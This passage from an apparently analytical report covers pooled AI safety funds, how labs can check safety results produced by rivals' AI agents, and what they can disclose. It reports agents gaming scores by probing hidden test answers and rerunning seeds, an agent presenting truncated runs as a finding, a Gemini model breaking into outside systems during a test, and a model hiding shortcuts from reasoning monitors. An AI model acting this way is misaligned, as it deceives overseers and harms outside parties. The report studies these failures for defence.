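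The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that the institute's staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. These applicants then worked with a project adviser to improve their plans before outside reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won grants, a slightly lower success rate than at the AISF, but the shortlisted applicants who missed out had also received some help with their plans.

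Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover more basic research than the AISF's do. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Both projects are good candidates for pooled money because neither is likely to help a lab with its next release.

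Funders have some say in which proposals the Alignment Project selects. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires the final panel to be independent of the advisers who helped with the proposals. But it also lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, and the final decisions take these reviews into account. OpenAI said that its money does not "influence the existing process", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This is compatible with the guidance, because the existing process already gives funders a say. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received one of the grants while Bengio was on the advisory board. He may have had no part in the decision, but in a field this small a fund should publish its rules on when advisers must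 step aside.

Government backing has not made the Alignment Project permanent. In February 2026 the British government said a second round would open that summer. By August applications were closed, and the UK AI Security Institute said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Whether funders steer the research

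Companies that pay for research on their own products have a stake in the results. They can influence those results without asking anyone to falsify data, by funding questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt them. Two older industry-funded bodies show how much this influence depends on a fund's rules.

In January 1954, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in newspapers nationwide. They promised to fund research on tobacco and health under a respected scientist, with an advisory board of scientists who had no interest in the industry. The body they created, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1964, spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. Much of the science was sound. *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings,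 Sciandra, Gingrass and colleagues, 1991) surveyed CTR grantees and found that most agreed that smoking causes lung cancer. But many grants funded general research on disease that could not settle whether cigarettes were to blame, and the companies could cite the council's work as a sign that the question was still open.

When the tobacco companies wanted more specific research, they bypassed the advisory board. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero, Barnes, Hanauer and colleagues, 1995) uses internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to show that industry lawyers picked "special projects", often with lawsuits in mind. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had used the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) as part of a decades-long fraud. By then the CTR had closed under the 1998 settlement between the companies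 and the US states.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded in 1980, has a much better reputation. It studies the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle and engine manufacturers have each paid about half of its core budget. The two sides often disagreed about regulation, so each wanted findings that the other could not dismiss. One committee of independent scientists selects and oversees the studies. A second committee, which had no part in selecting them, reviews the finished work, and HEI publishes the results, whatever they are, with that committee's commentary.

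HEI faced its hardest test in the 1990s, when two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. The EPA relied on them for new limits in 1997, and industry groups attacked the studies and demanded the raw data. Harvard, which had run one of them, agreed to let HEI arrange an independent check. Krewski, Burnett, Goldberg and colleagues audited the data, repeated the calculations and tried other statistical methods. Their *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study of Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality* (2000) largely confirmed the original findings. This strengthened the case for a regulation that much of industry opposed, even though half of HEI's money came from vehicle makers.

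The Health Effects Institute (HEI) and the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) both paid outside scientists and had scientific boards, so appointing an advisory committee does not prove that a fund is independent. HEI's funders had opposing interests, its committees controlled every study, and it had to publish the results. A single industry funded the CTR, and the companies' lawyers could bypass its board.

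| Rule | HEI | CTR | AISF under Meridian | AISF under the FMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders have opposing interests | Yes, government and industry | No | Partly, companies and philanthropies | Partly, companies and philanthropies |
| Funders have no part in choosing grants | Yes | No, lawyers chose some | Mostly, but company experts sat on the advisory committee | Doubtful, the FMF manages the grants and has not named the reviewers |
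| A separate group judges finished work | Yes | No | No, applicants planned their own peer review | None announced |
| Unwelcome results come out | Yes, HEI publishes all results | No guarantee | Open release was the default | Open release was the default in the calls, subject to hazard review |

The AISF was more like HEI before 2025 than it is now. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Fund* page from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) described Meridian as an independent administrator. The FMF now manages the grants. It explains that it is a trade association under US tax law, with a board of representatives from its member companies. In 2025, most of the six board members worked in policy or public affairs, and four of the six companies had paid into the fund. The funders therefore now oversee the body that manages the grants, and the fund has lost its main protection against being steered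 by them.

This doesn't show that the companies have steered the fund. The VCT is good evidence that they didn't in the first round, because OpenAI and Google helped pay for a fund whose best-known result was that an OpenAI model could give better virology advice than most virologists. The second-round grants went to respected groups for work that could also embarrass the labs. FAR.AI, for example, is measuring the gap between how safe models seem and how well they withstand determined attackers. But if a fund avoided some subjects, there would be little evidence of it, as the tobacco case shows. The AISF's calls don't mention whether companies keep their safety promises or how they use unreleased models internally. These subjects may fall outside a technical programme, but they are also the ones where findings could damage the funders most.

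There is a case for keeping companies close to a fund, because they know which failures occur in the newest models and are more likely to use research they helped to shape. In a transition notice, the AI Safety Fund presented the FMF's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. HEI gets much of this benefit by asking its sponsors which questions matter to them while leaving the choice of studies to its own scientists. The AISF could do the same at little cost. The FMF would keep the accounts and collect suggestions from its members, while a panel without company employees would choose the grants and publish the names of its own members. The fund has at most $2.8 million left, so the panel would have few grants to decide, but the rules would be in place if the companies ever contribute again.

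### Access, computing power and AI labour

Companies can also contribute things that money does not easily buy, and for safety research the most valuable of these may be access to models. A researcher with an ordinary customer account sees a model with its safeguards on. If it refuses to answer a question about viruses, the researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking the answer. The researcher could find out by testing a version without the safeguards, which the lab that trained the model usually has. Lending it would be a small burden on the lab, although the researchers would have to keep it secure.

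Providing access to a model also gives the lab power over the research. The lab can withdraw the model after a critical paper, or require approval before publication. If the model runs on the lab's servers, the lab may be able to read the researcher's experiments before they are published. A pooled fund can negotiate for all its grantees and so get better terms than a single university would. It should ask for access that lasts as long as the grant, and for a ban on using logs of the experiments for anything except security. It should also ask for a right to publish, which the lab can delay only for a fixed time while it fixes a vulnerability.

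Computing power is easier to arrange. AWS offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation and one of the project's backers. Grantees can also receive API credits, which pay for requests to a company's model. Individual labs run similar schemes outside any pool. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to support safety research on models with openly available weights (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

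Credits look the same as cash in an announcement, but they are worth less to the recipient because they cannot pay salaries and they tie the work to the donor's products. Their face value may also exceed the donor's cost, which may be little more than electricity if its chips would otherwise be idle. A fund with a contribution formula therefore needs a rule for valuing credits, or companies will meet their obligations with spare capacity. One simple rule is to require a minimum share in cash and to count credits at the lowest price the donor charges any large customer.

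Neither the AISF nor the Alignment Project lists AI labour among its donors' contributions, though a grantee can spend API credits on running agents. At the hourly costs that Chen and colleagues reported ($4 for an agent, $150 for a person), the average second-round AISF grant of about $470,000 would buy nearly 120,000 hours of agent time or a little over 3,000 hours of human work. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage because it leaves out the cost of their chips and of the people who have to check their work.

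A lab could contribute this labour by running its own agents on questions the fund has chosen, or by giving grantees the means to run them. The second option is safer for the fund's independence because the grantee writes the instructions, keeps the transcripts and can repeat the work with another company's model. If the lab runs the agents, it also decides which of their many attempts others see, as the cigarette companies' lawyers did with their special projects. A fund that accepts such help should require the full record of failed attempts and set aside cash for people outside the lab to check the results.

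## Checking safety results produced by another company's AI

A lab that receives a safety result from a rival's AI must check whether the result is sound and whether it holds for the lab's own models. Experiments since early 2026 show that AI agents can raise safety scores quickly and cheaply. The experimenters also caught and published many of their agents' mistakes, which show how such scores can mislead.

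### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on weak-to-strong supervision. This is the problem of how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves when they can no longer reliably tell which answers are right. The experiment used a small version of the problem, in which a weak model with half a billion parameters takes the place of the human. It judges which of two chat replies is better and makes many mistakes. The task is to train a model eight times larger on these judgments so that it does as well as if it had learned from correct ones.

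The score is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct answers − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, and the computing and model use cost about $18,000.

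The methods did not always work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and programming data, adjusting only the settings. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on programming because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there than in mathematics. The researchers also tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's judgments, so the method may still work there. A lab that tests a rival's method and sees no gain will often be unsure whether the fault lies in the method or in how the lab applied it.

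In August, Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception across several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. These averages favor the agents because they tried more than 150 methods in a run and kept the best, whereas the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

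For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But the original models had only two to seven billion parameters, so even the larger ones were far smaller than a frontier lab's main model.

Chen and colleagues also had an agent, Claude Sonnet 5, search for a fix directly on a large model. The model was an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The score comes from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test a model's behaviour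 in varied scenarios. Sonnet 5 was optimising this score, so the result still needs to be confirmed with a test that was not used in the search.

Together with the failed transfer to Sonnet 4, this suggests that a rival may get more from the search procedure than from a finished method. Anthropic has released the software that runs its agents, so another lab can run the search with its own agents on its own model.

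### How good the agents' research judgment is

OpenAI's figures on how often agents finish their assigned tasks do not separate research judgment from programming skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of that judgment on its own. The model being tested chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, shared by all the models, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. The eight tasks include making a model resist adversarial prompts.

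Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt at each task became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency with which leading models reach an expert's result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results doubles only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, which many safety questions lack.

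Agents do worse on more open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

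Relying on a first attempt can produce a false finding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only its write-up could easily have believed it.

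The agents are also poor judges of whether their work is good enough. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the central questions of unpublished conference papers. The people who wrote those papers graded the results, giving one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had reviewed their drafts with several AI tools, which found some of the same faults as the graders, but the agents mostly failed to fix them and gave too much weight to the most lenient tool.

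AI judges also overrated work on freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, they scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times as high as human evaluators did, although they ranked the models in the right order. A lab can therefore use AI reviewers to decide which results to examine first, but it should not let them decide which to accept.

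### Why mathematical proofs are easier to check

Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean and have software verify every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this lets them build on a result without relying on the reputation of its author or journal. Competing labs would benefit greatly from a similar way to check safety results, since none of them can rely much on a rival's word.

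OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows what checking proofs in Lean adds. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but human readers still have to find such errors in more than half of the results.

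The manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed to its model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland called on the company to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve. Those failures would show how capable the model is, but they don't affect whether a verified proof is correct. For a safety result, however, a good score means much less if it is the best of 4,000 attempts, because some attempts will score well by luck.

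Even a verified proof establishes only the theorem as written, which may not be what the announcement described. OpenAI presented another of its proofs as part of a famous problem in mathematical physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that this proof establishes a weak form of existence that the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. Lean cannot detect this kind of mismatch, so a person has to compare the theorem with the claim.

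In alignment research, that mismatch is the main difficulty. Nobody knows how to state "this model is honest" as a theorem, so researchers measure something related, such as how often the model lies on test questions. The measure can improve while the behaviour stays the same. In the mathematics version of Wen and colleagues' task, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could score well by picking it, without working out how a strong model learns from a weak one.

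In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. They expect the danger to be greatest in work that has no clear standard of success. A lab that receives another company's results should therefore be most cautious with broad conclusions, such as a claim that a model is safe to release, and can more readily trust a method that lowers a specific error rate.

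### Checks for a receiving lab

The easiest check is to rerun the sender's code on the sender's data. This catches programming errors, missing settings, and scores that do not match the write-up. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a project in which AI agents published 936 studies, and running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. The receiver should also repeat the training with several new random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a run, because some of Wen and colleagues' agents tried many seeds and kept the one with the best result. If the sender keeps its code secret, a failed reproduction may be due to the receiver's own mistake in rebuilding it.

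Rerunning an experiment repeats any flaw in its design. GPT-6 Astra's code would have cut off the same models again and appeared to confirm its false finding.

The receiver can next test the method on data and models that the sender's agents never used. This exposes methods that succeeded by luck or that fit only the original test. These checks need not cost much. *rTaste* (2026) found that AI models can propose sound small experiments that check a new paper's claims for a few dollars each. But one new benchmark is not enough. Wen and colleagues set aside harder mathematics and programming problems to catch methods that exploited patterns in the data, but those methods also did well on the harder problems because the same patterns appeared there. The receiver should take its tests from unrelated sources and vary the format, for example by testing a method developed for chatbots on an agent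 that uses tools.

A method that passes can still fail on the receiver's model, because it may depend on an ability that model lacks or fix a fault it no longer has. Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. Labs can already run tests such as Petri on their own models, and Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025. But checking a training method means retraining the model, which only its owner can do.

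Retraining also shows whether the method makes the model worse at other things. Chen and colleagues' general-ability tests were so small that a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to disqualify a method. The reported method lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. A receiver that sells its model would want to detect much smaller losses. It should also test the model again after any later training, because Chen and colleagues did not examine whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

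To check for gaming, the receiver asks how an agent could have raised its score without improving the behaviour. This takes the code and, if possible, the record of failed attempts. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the programming data, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need either model's judgment. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

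Chen and colleagues kept the test questions away from their agents and used an AI monitor to search the records afterwards. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, none of which produced a reported method. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Agents still tend to reveal such plans there, but Anthropic warns that future models may not. This kind of search also misses tricks that nobody thought to look for.

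People should then review the central claim. They should check whether the evidence supports what the sender says about the model's behaviour or only a narrower statement about a test score, and whether there is a simpler explanation, such as an output limit that cut off the answers. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying their agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, but they expect agents rewarded only for scores to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. Bad writing is already a problem; a reviewer in the conference-paper experiment called the agents' prose "dense and heavily hedged". Because expert time is scarce, it makes sense to save this review for results that have passed the other checks.

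All these checks are designed mainly to find honest mistakes. A deliberately flawed result could pass several of them, so the receiving company should choose its own tests and keep them private.

### A worked example

Suppose lab A's agents try 2,000 methods for reducing deception in a small open model. Lab A knows from many earlier tests that the untrained model deceives on 50% of questions. With the best method, the model deceives on only 38% of the questions in a 200-question test, and lab A offers this method to lab B.

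Chance typically moves a score on 200 questions by about 3.5 points in either direction, so a useless method would show a drop of 12 points or more only about once in 3,000 tests. If lab A had tried only one method, a 12-point drop would therefore be strong evidence that it worked. But lab A tried 2,000 methods, and if none of them worked, the luckiest would still be expected to show a drop of about 12 points. Lab B can't know that the result is no better than chance would produce unless lab A discloses how many methods it tried.

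Lab B reruns the code for $20 and gets 38% again, because it used the same questions and random seed. It then writes 1,000 new questions, at $5 each, and tests the small model with and without the method. Deception falls from 50% to 43%. This 7-point difference is about three times what chance would typically produce, so the method probably works, though less well than lab A reported.

Next, lab B spends $20,000 to apply the method to its own model, which deceives on 12% of the new questions before the training and 10% after it. Chance could explain a 2-point drop on 1,000 questions, so lab B writes another 4,000 for $20,000. The drop is still 2 points, which is about three times the difference that chance would typically produce with 5,000 questions. An expert then reviews the claim for 40 hours at $150 an hour. Lab B has spent about $51,000 in total to learn that the method works on its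 model but prevents only about one in six deceptive answers. The method may still be worth using if it does little harm to the model's other abilities.

Lab A could also send every method that passed its test instead of only the best. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 methods work, and each test passes 90% of working methods and 5% of useless ones. Suppose also that half the working methods fail on lab B's model, and that lab B already has its new questions, so testing a method on the small model costs $20.

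| Stage | Methods that work | Methods that do not | Cost to lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's agents try them | 20 | 1,980 | $0 |
| They pass lab A's test | 18 | 99 | $0 |
| They pass lab B's new questions | 16 | 5 | $2,340 |
| They pass on lab B's own model | 7 | 1 | $420,000 |

About 85% of the methods that lab A sends are useless, even though its test passes a useless method only one time in twenty. Lab B would spend $2.34 million testing all 117 on its own model. Testing them on the small model first saves about $1.9 million but wrongly rejects about two methods that work.

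These numbers account only for luck. A method that exploits flaws in the measure could still raise the score on the new questions and on lab B's own model, so lab B would still want an expert to examine the remaining eight, at $6,000 each.

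## Deciding what can be disclosed to a rival

To check a safety result properly, the receiving lab wants the code, the data and the record of failed attempts. The lab that owns the result has most reason to keep these parts secret. It should therefore decide separately whether to disclose each part. Otherwise it may withhold a harmless finding because of one sensitive transcript.

### Sorting a result by what it reveals

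A lab can sort a result in four steps:

1. Separate the finding from the method, the code, the data, any trained weights and the transcripts of the agents' work.
2. For each part, find out whether a customer, another company or a government can forbid disclosure. The lab can give up its own secrets, but it cannot waive anyone else's rights.
3. Ask what an attacker could do with the part, and what a rival could do with it besides making its models safer.
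4. Remove or rewrite whatever causes a problem, then ask a researcher from outside the project whether the rest would still help another lab. If it wouldn't, send more of the result to fewer people.

For a method that trains a model to deceive less, the sorting might look like this:

| Part | What it can reveal | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | That the failure exists and how common it is | Publish it in most cases |
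| Method | How the company trains its models | Demonstrate it on an openly available model |
| Code | The design of internal software | Rewrite it for public tools |
| Training data | Customers' text, or dangerous content | Replace it with invented examples |
| Transcripts | Internal documents, unreleased models, the agents' reasoning | Send a list of attempts and their scores |

The list of attempts is a cheap substitute for the transcripts. It still tells the receiver how many methods the agents tried.

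### Capability spillover

The best-known example of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train AI systems towards goals that people cannot easily write down. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

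Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied RLHF to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred the outputs of their model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and other labs adopted it too, so a method that began as safety research helped to start a commercial race.

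In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano argued that training on human demonstrations worked nearly as well as RLHF, so holding RLHF back would have delayed AI progress only slightly. He also argued that researchers needed basic methods like it before they could study harder problems. He was defending his own research, and his claim about what would have happened without it can't be tested. RLHF is also an unusual safety result because it improves a model's answers to almost every request, while a test for knowledge of dangerous viruses has no comparable commercial use.

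Labs should estimate how much each safety result would help a rival commercially. Chen and colleagues' agents found methods that lowered scores for following instructions, so a rival would gain little commercially from those methods. The software that ran the agents could be more useful to a rival, because a company could use it to search for ways to improve results on a programming benchmark. Anthropic decided to release it despite this risk.

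Anthropic was more cautious about disclosing evidence of how fast it was progressing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

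In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for not publishing the details: they were commercially sensitive, and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious because a report warning that AI progress is dangerously fast would make the danger worse if rivals used its evidence to speed up.

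Both reasons justify the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much the commercial reason mattered. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that readers now have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow progress down, which governments would want to see as much as competitors would.

METR kept the right to describe its access, to say that Anthropic had removed material, and to say whether a conclusion depended on that material. A lab that withholds evidence from a rival could offer the same information, so the rival would at least know how much it was taking on trust.

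### Misuse

Some safety results would help an attacker directly. A set of prompts that gets past one model's safeguards may work on another model, and the answer key to a test of dangerous knowledge contains that knowledge. A rival lab is unlikely to attack anyone, but every extra copy can leak. Google took a similar precaution with a whole model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it first released only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

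Secrecy also leaves other labs exposed to failures they could have found. In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into three outside computer systems during a security test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that Google learned of this only in July. Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, discovered the incident when it reviewed its earlier work in response to news of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

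A lab can usually warn others without giving instructions for breaking into anything, and the warning that helped Irregular did not need any. For example, a lab can announce that agents guessed passwords during a test connected to the internet, but leave out the passwords and the names of the systems. If other labs need the details to fix a flaw, it can send those details privately and publish them later. Software security researchers already do this. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

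### Trade secrets and the lack of a human author

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret, such as limiting access and requiring confidentiality agreements. An owner who publishes the information, or gives it to someone with no duty to keep it confidential, loses this protection. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that such a disclosure extinguishes the owner's property right.

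Caution is sensible because a company cannot take back a disclosure. But trade secret law does not stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently or working it out from a product. When AI agents can try hundreds of methods in a few days, rivals may soon find the same one, which would make it less valuable to keep secret.

A company that wants to publish and still control the use of its work would normally rely on patents for methods and copyright for code and text. In the United States, both require a human contribution:

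- **Copyright:** A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that writing prompts is generally not enough. People can still own what they add themselves, such as creative edits or the arrangement of the material.
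- **Patents:** Another appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor. Guidance from the US patent office in November 2025 treats AI as a tool and asks whether a person conceived the invention. Under the case law, this takes a specific solution to the problem, and a general goal or research plan does not suffice.

It would be hard to name a human inventor on a patent for the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents came up with. Trade secret law doesn't require a human inventor, so secrecy may be the only legal protection an AI-generated method can get. An open-source licence may also be weaker than it looks, because conditions such as crediting the author generally depend on copyright, which AI-generated work may lack.

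These rules probably push labs towards secrecy, though less for safety results than for other research. A lab that wants its rivals to be safer has no use for a patent that stops them from copying the method. Publication also makes it harder for anyone else to patent the same idea.

A confidentiality agreement lets a rival use a secret without ending the secret's legal protection. But if the rival later releases something similar, the lab that shared the secret may accuse it of misuse. The rival's lawyers may therefore prefer to receive less information, or to wait for publication.

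### Contracts and transcripts

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Suppose Claude wrote the training examples for a safety method that Anthropic wants to send to OpenAI. To use them, OpenAI would have to train its own model on Claude's output, which Anthropic's terms prohibit. Anthropic could permit this in writing for that dataset and purpose. It could not give such permission if its agents had used a Google model to write the examples, so a lab should record which models contributed to each result.

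The companies have good reason for these terms, because a small amount of model output can teach another model a lot. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, and they report that it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

A transcript of AI research is valuable training data because it shows how a strong agent picks an experiment, reacts to a surprising result and decides when to give up. A rival could train its own agents to imitate these decisions and use them for capability research, even if the transcript was about deception in a tiny model. The company that shared it would struggle to prove the misuse.

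OpenAI has been careful with its models' full reasoning even when dealing with a government evaluator. It temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute to process this reasoning only with OpenAI models, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

A frontier lab learns less from a rival's transcripts than a weaker company would, because its own agents are already about as good. Including the agent's reasoning may also make violations harder for an AI reviewer to catch. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. A receiver that uses AI to search for cheating may do better with a log of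 commands, code changes and scores, which also reveals much less.

### Customers' information

A lab's agents may work where they could see information that belongs to its customers. Suppose a university team uses a lab's model to work on an unpublished test for deception, and the lab later announces that its own agents devised nearly the same test. The team may suspect that the agents, or the people guiding them, saw its work.

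The lab may reply that it does not train its models on customers' conversations and that its researchers cannot read them. Both sides could be telling the truth, since two groups working on the same problem can arrive at the same idea. But an outsider cannot confirm this without records of what the agents and their supervisors had seen.

A failure report based on a real conversation can reveal a customer's unpublished idea to a rival lab, and the customer may then lose a trade secret or the chance of a patent. Removing names does not prevent this, because the idea itself is confidential. Agents that produce results for exchange should therefore work without access to customers' data, and the lab should log everything they read. When the evidence comes from a real incident, the lab can recreate the failure with invented prompts or ask the customer for permission to share the original.

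### Export controls

US export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Sending controlled information to Google DeepMind's head office in London is an export, and so is showing it to certain foreign employees in California. Most safety results are unlikely to need a licence, but tools for breaking into computers and detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens could. The Commerce Department introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, then announced in May that it would not enforce it.

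The rules generally do not apply to information that is already public, so a lab may need a licence to send a rival something in confidence that it could lawfully have published. Lawyers should therefore check private exchanges too, though avoiding the need for a licence does not justify publishing a dangerous result.

### What Google gave away

Google published an unflattering result in October 2026. During reinforcement learning, a model can raise its score by taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers penalise this, but in one training run the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

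Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the analysis, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

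Rivals already knew about the danger. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had studied it in 2025, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, had warned that readable reasoning was fragile. Google added a measurement from a mistake in its own training. It also reported a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in the original run.

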